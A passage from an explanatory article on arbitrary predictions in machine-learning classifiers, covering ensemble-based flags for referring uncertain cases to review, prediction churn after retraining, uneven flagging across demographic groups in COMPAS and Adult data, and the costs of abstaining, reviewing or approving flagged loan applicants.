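where $f_k$ is the score from model $k$, $\bar f$ is the average score of all the models, and $v$ is a slightly altered version of the input. The alterations apply to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. A case therefore gets a high value if the average score is far from 0.5 and small changes hardly affect the individual scores.

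Using several models helps because a single model can be confidently wrong. Suppose three models give a case a score of 0.95, two give it 0.05, and small changes to the input don't affect these scores. Each model alone would have a consistency of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Their average score is 0.59, so together they have a consistency of only 0.09, and the system would probably refer the case.

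The detailed results are for BERT on the sentence pairs. The average of all 100 models was wrong on about 17% of pairs. With one model, about 40% of its errors were not sent for review. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100, and ten models were enough for most of the improvement. Larger ensembles caught more errors partly because they referred more pairs for review, including more that did not need it.

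Banerjee and colleagues choose the highest threshold that keeps referrals within the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points. On the sentence pairs, that limit is about 32% of cases. At the limit, the system would refer about 15 pairs that the models got wrong and 17 that they got right for every 100 pairs, and about three errors would go unreviewed. A random 32% of pairs would include only about a third of the errors, so the referrals are much better than chance, but more than half of the reviewers' work would be unnecessary.

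Most errors that go unflagged are cases where the models agree on the wrong label. If all 100 models give the wrong label a score of 0.95 and small changes make no difference, consistency is close to its maximum. Adding more versions of the same model may not help, because they all start from the same pretrained network. The problem also occurs outside language models. The random forests on COMPAS were wrong about 23% of the people on whom at least 87 of 101 agreed.

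Estimating consistency from one model would take less computation. Faisal Hamman and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2025, for language models that classify tabular data. The score is the model's confidence in a label minus the average change in that confidence when the input is altered slightly. Banerjee and colleagues found that it tracked disagreement among the 100 models moderately well on the sentence pairs and much less well on the film reviews.

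That comparison may be unfair to the score that takes less compute. Banerjee and colleagues object that this score is low when a model steadily predicts the negative label. That is true if the score always uses the model's confidence in the positive label, but they also note that Hamman and colleagues use its confidence in the label it predicts. If a model steadily gives the positive label a 5% chance, the confidence used would then be 95% instead of 5%.

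### Predictions that change when a model is updated

Flags can also be useful if they show which predictions will change when a lender or hospital retrains its model on new data. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of predictions that change "predictive churn". If a model with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%, churn can range from 1% to 19%, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

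The researchers trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage records and flagged the test cases on which near-optimal networks with different random seeds disagreed. They then tested a small and a large model update. The old model had seen 95% of the data in the small update and half in the large one, while the new model saw all of it. They also tested an "uncertainty-aware" network, which accounts for how far a new case is from the training data. The table shows what share of the predictions that changed after each update had already been flagged.

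| Data | Network | Small update | Large update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | standard | 73% | 58% |
| Credit | standard | 85% | 47% |
| Mortgages | standard | 78% | 68% |
| Adult | uncertainty-aware | 91% | 64% |
| Credit | uncertainty-aware | 81% | 67% |
| Mortgages | uncertainty-aware | 81% | 44% |

After a small update, most of the predictions that changed had been flagged. After a large one, between a third and just over half of those that changed had not been flagged. This makes sense because retraining on the old data with new seeds can't reveal how new data will change the model.

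The flags were also quite specific. On the Adult data, the standard networks disagreed on 4.7% of cases, and the small update changed 2.8% of predictions. Since 73% of the changed predictions had been flagged, about 43% of flagged predictions changed, compared with less than 1% of the others. These estimates are rough because the reported figures are not always consistent. For the standard networks on mortgages, only 2.1% of cases were flagged and the large update changed 4.2% of predictions, so the flags could hardly have covered the reported 68% of changes. The uncertainty-aware networks flagged more of the changes after most updates, but they also flagged more cases overall, between 10% and 14%.

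Before updating its model, a bank could have someone check the flagged applications, so that a customer isn't refused one month and approved the next only because the model was retrained. But a changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new model may have corrected the old model's error.

### Who gets flagged

Withholding can affect some groups much more than others. In one of the data sets that Marx and colleagues used to predict rearrest for a violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians received conflicting predictions at a tolerance of 1%. If a court withheld every conflicting prediction, it would decide nearly three quarters of the African-Americans' cases without the model.

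Cooper and colleagues found no such gap in their COMPAS data, where they withheld 54% of predictions for both non-white and white defendants. The two results aren't directly comparable. Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers and flagged a person if even one gave a different prediction from the baseline, whereas Cooper and colleagues required at least 15 of 101 forests to differ from the rest. Cooper and colleagues also predicted reoffending of any kind and divided people into groups differently. A court therefore can't use another study's results to assume that its own flags will be spread evenly across groups.

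Withholding predictions at the same rate in two groups can still widen the gap between them. A single forest predicted reoffending for 48% of non-white defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 13 percentage points. Among defendants who still received predictions after withholding, the figures were 46% and 21%, a gap of 24 points. The system had withheld the same share of predictions in each group, but the cases withheld in the white group were more often ones that a forest would have labeled as likely to reoffend.

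On Old Adult, the forests withheld 28% of predictions for men and 11% for women. One likely reason is that they predicted a high income for 30% of men but only 10% of women, so low income was a safer guess for women. The two-stage version withheld 5% of predictions for men and 2% for women. This narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 3, but predictions for men were still more than twice as likely to be withheld.

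Cooper and colleagues argue that it may be better to abstain more often for one group than to make more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions about it. Whether it is better depends on what happens after the model abstains. The group flagged more often may benefit if a flag leads to a careful hearing, but if flagged cases wait for weeks, the delay harms that group more.

### Abstaining, reviewing or deciding in the person's favor

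Abstention only postpones the decision, and an applicant who hears nothing from the bank has no loan, just like one who was refused. To compare the options, suppose a bank has flagged 100 applicants, half of whom would repay, and that its models' majority vote predicts repayment no better than chance for them. A repaid loan earns the bank \$1,000 and a default costs it \$1,000.

| Response | Refused but would have repaid | Approved but default | Bank's net gain |
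|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority vote | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| Withhold and lend to nobody | 50 | 0 | $0 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 50 | $0 |
| Ask a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time | 15 | 15 | $20,000 minus the cost of review |

With these stakes, approving everyone costs the bank nothing on average, and nobody loses a loan because of an arbitrary choice of model. The same is true when a default costs more, if the bank has raised its threshold to match. If a default cost \$5,000, for example, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 83%, and it would again roughly break even on people whose chance is very close to 83%.

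Giving people the favorable outcome when models disagree is a worse choice if the models' scores are far apart. If two models give scores of 0.05 and 0.95 to a kind of applicant the bank has never lent to, approving all such applicants could be expensive. The favorable outcome can also harm someone else. Releasing every defendant with a contested prediction would spare some of them a needless detention, but other people might become victims of crimes that a better decision would have prevented.

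Review is worthwhile only if correcting mistakes saves more than the review costs. In the example, the bank could spend up to $200 per applicant, but if the reviewer were wrong half the time, any spending on review would be wasted. Banerjee and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. That may be nearly true for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It is much less plausible for loans and rearrests, where the outcome hasn't happened yet and a person may also do little better than chance at predicting it. A reviewer is most likely to help by finding information that the model's features leave out, such as why an applicant missed a payment.

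The number of flagged cases also matters. A bank that flags 2% of its applications can review each one, but a court that used the COMPAS forests to flag cases would have to review more than half of its caseload, and tired or hurried reviewers may approve whatever the model predicts.

Marx and colleagues argue that anyone whose prediction depends on the choice of model should be able to contest it and have a say in which model is used. They also point out that two equally good models can lead to contradictory explanations of why a bank refused a loan. An applicant who knows about the second model can better challenge the first one's explanation. Ganesh and colleagues note that arbitrariness isn't always harmful, since deliberate randomness can keep many institutions with similar models from all refusing the same person.

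A bank could find out which response works best by randomly assigning flagged applicants to the majority vote, a reviewer or automatic approval, and comparing the results. The automatically approved group would provide the repayment outcomes needed for this comparison.
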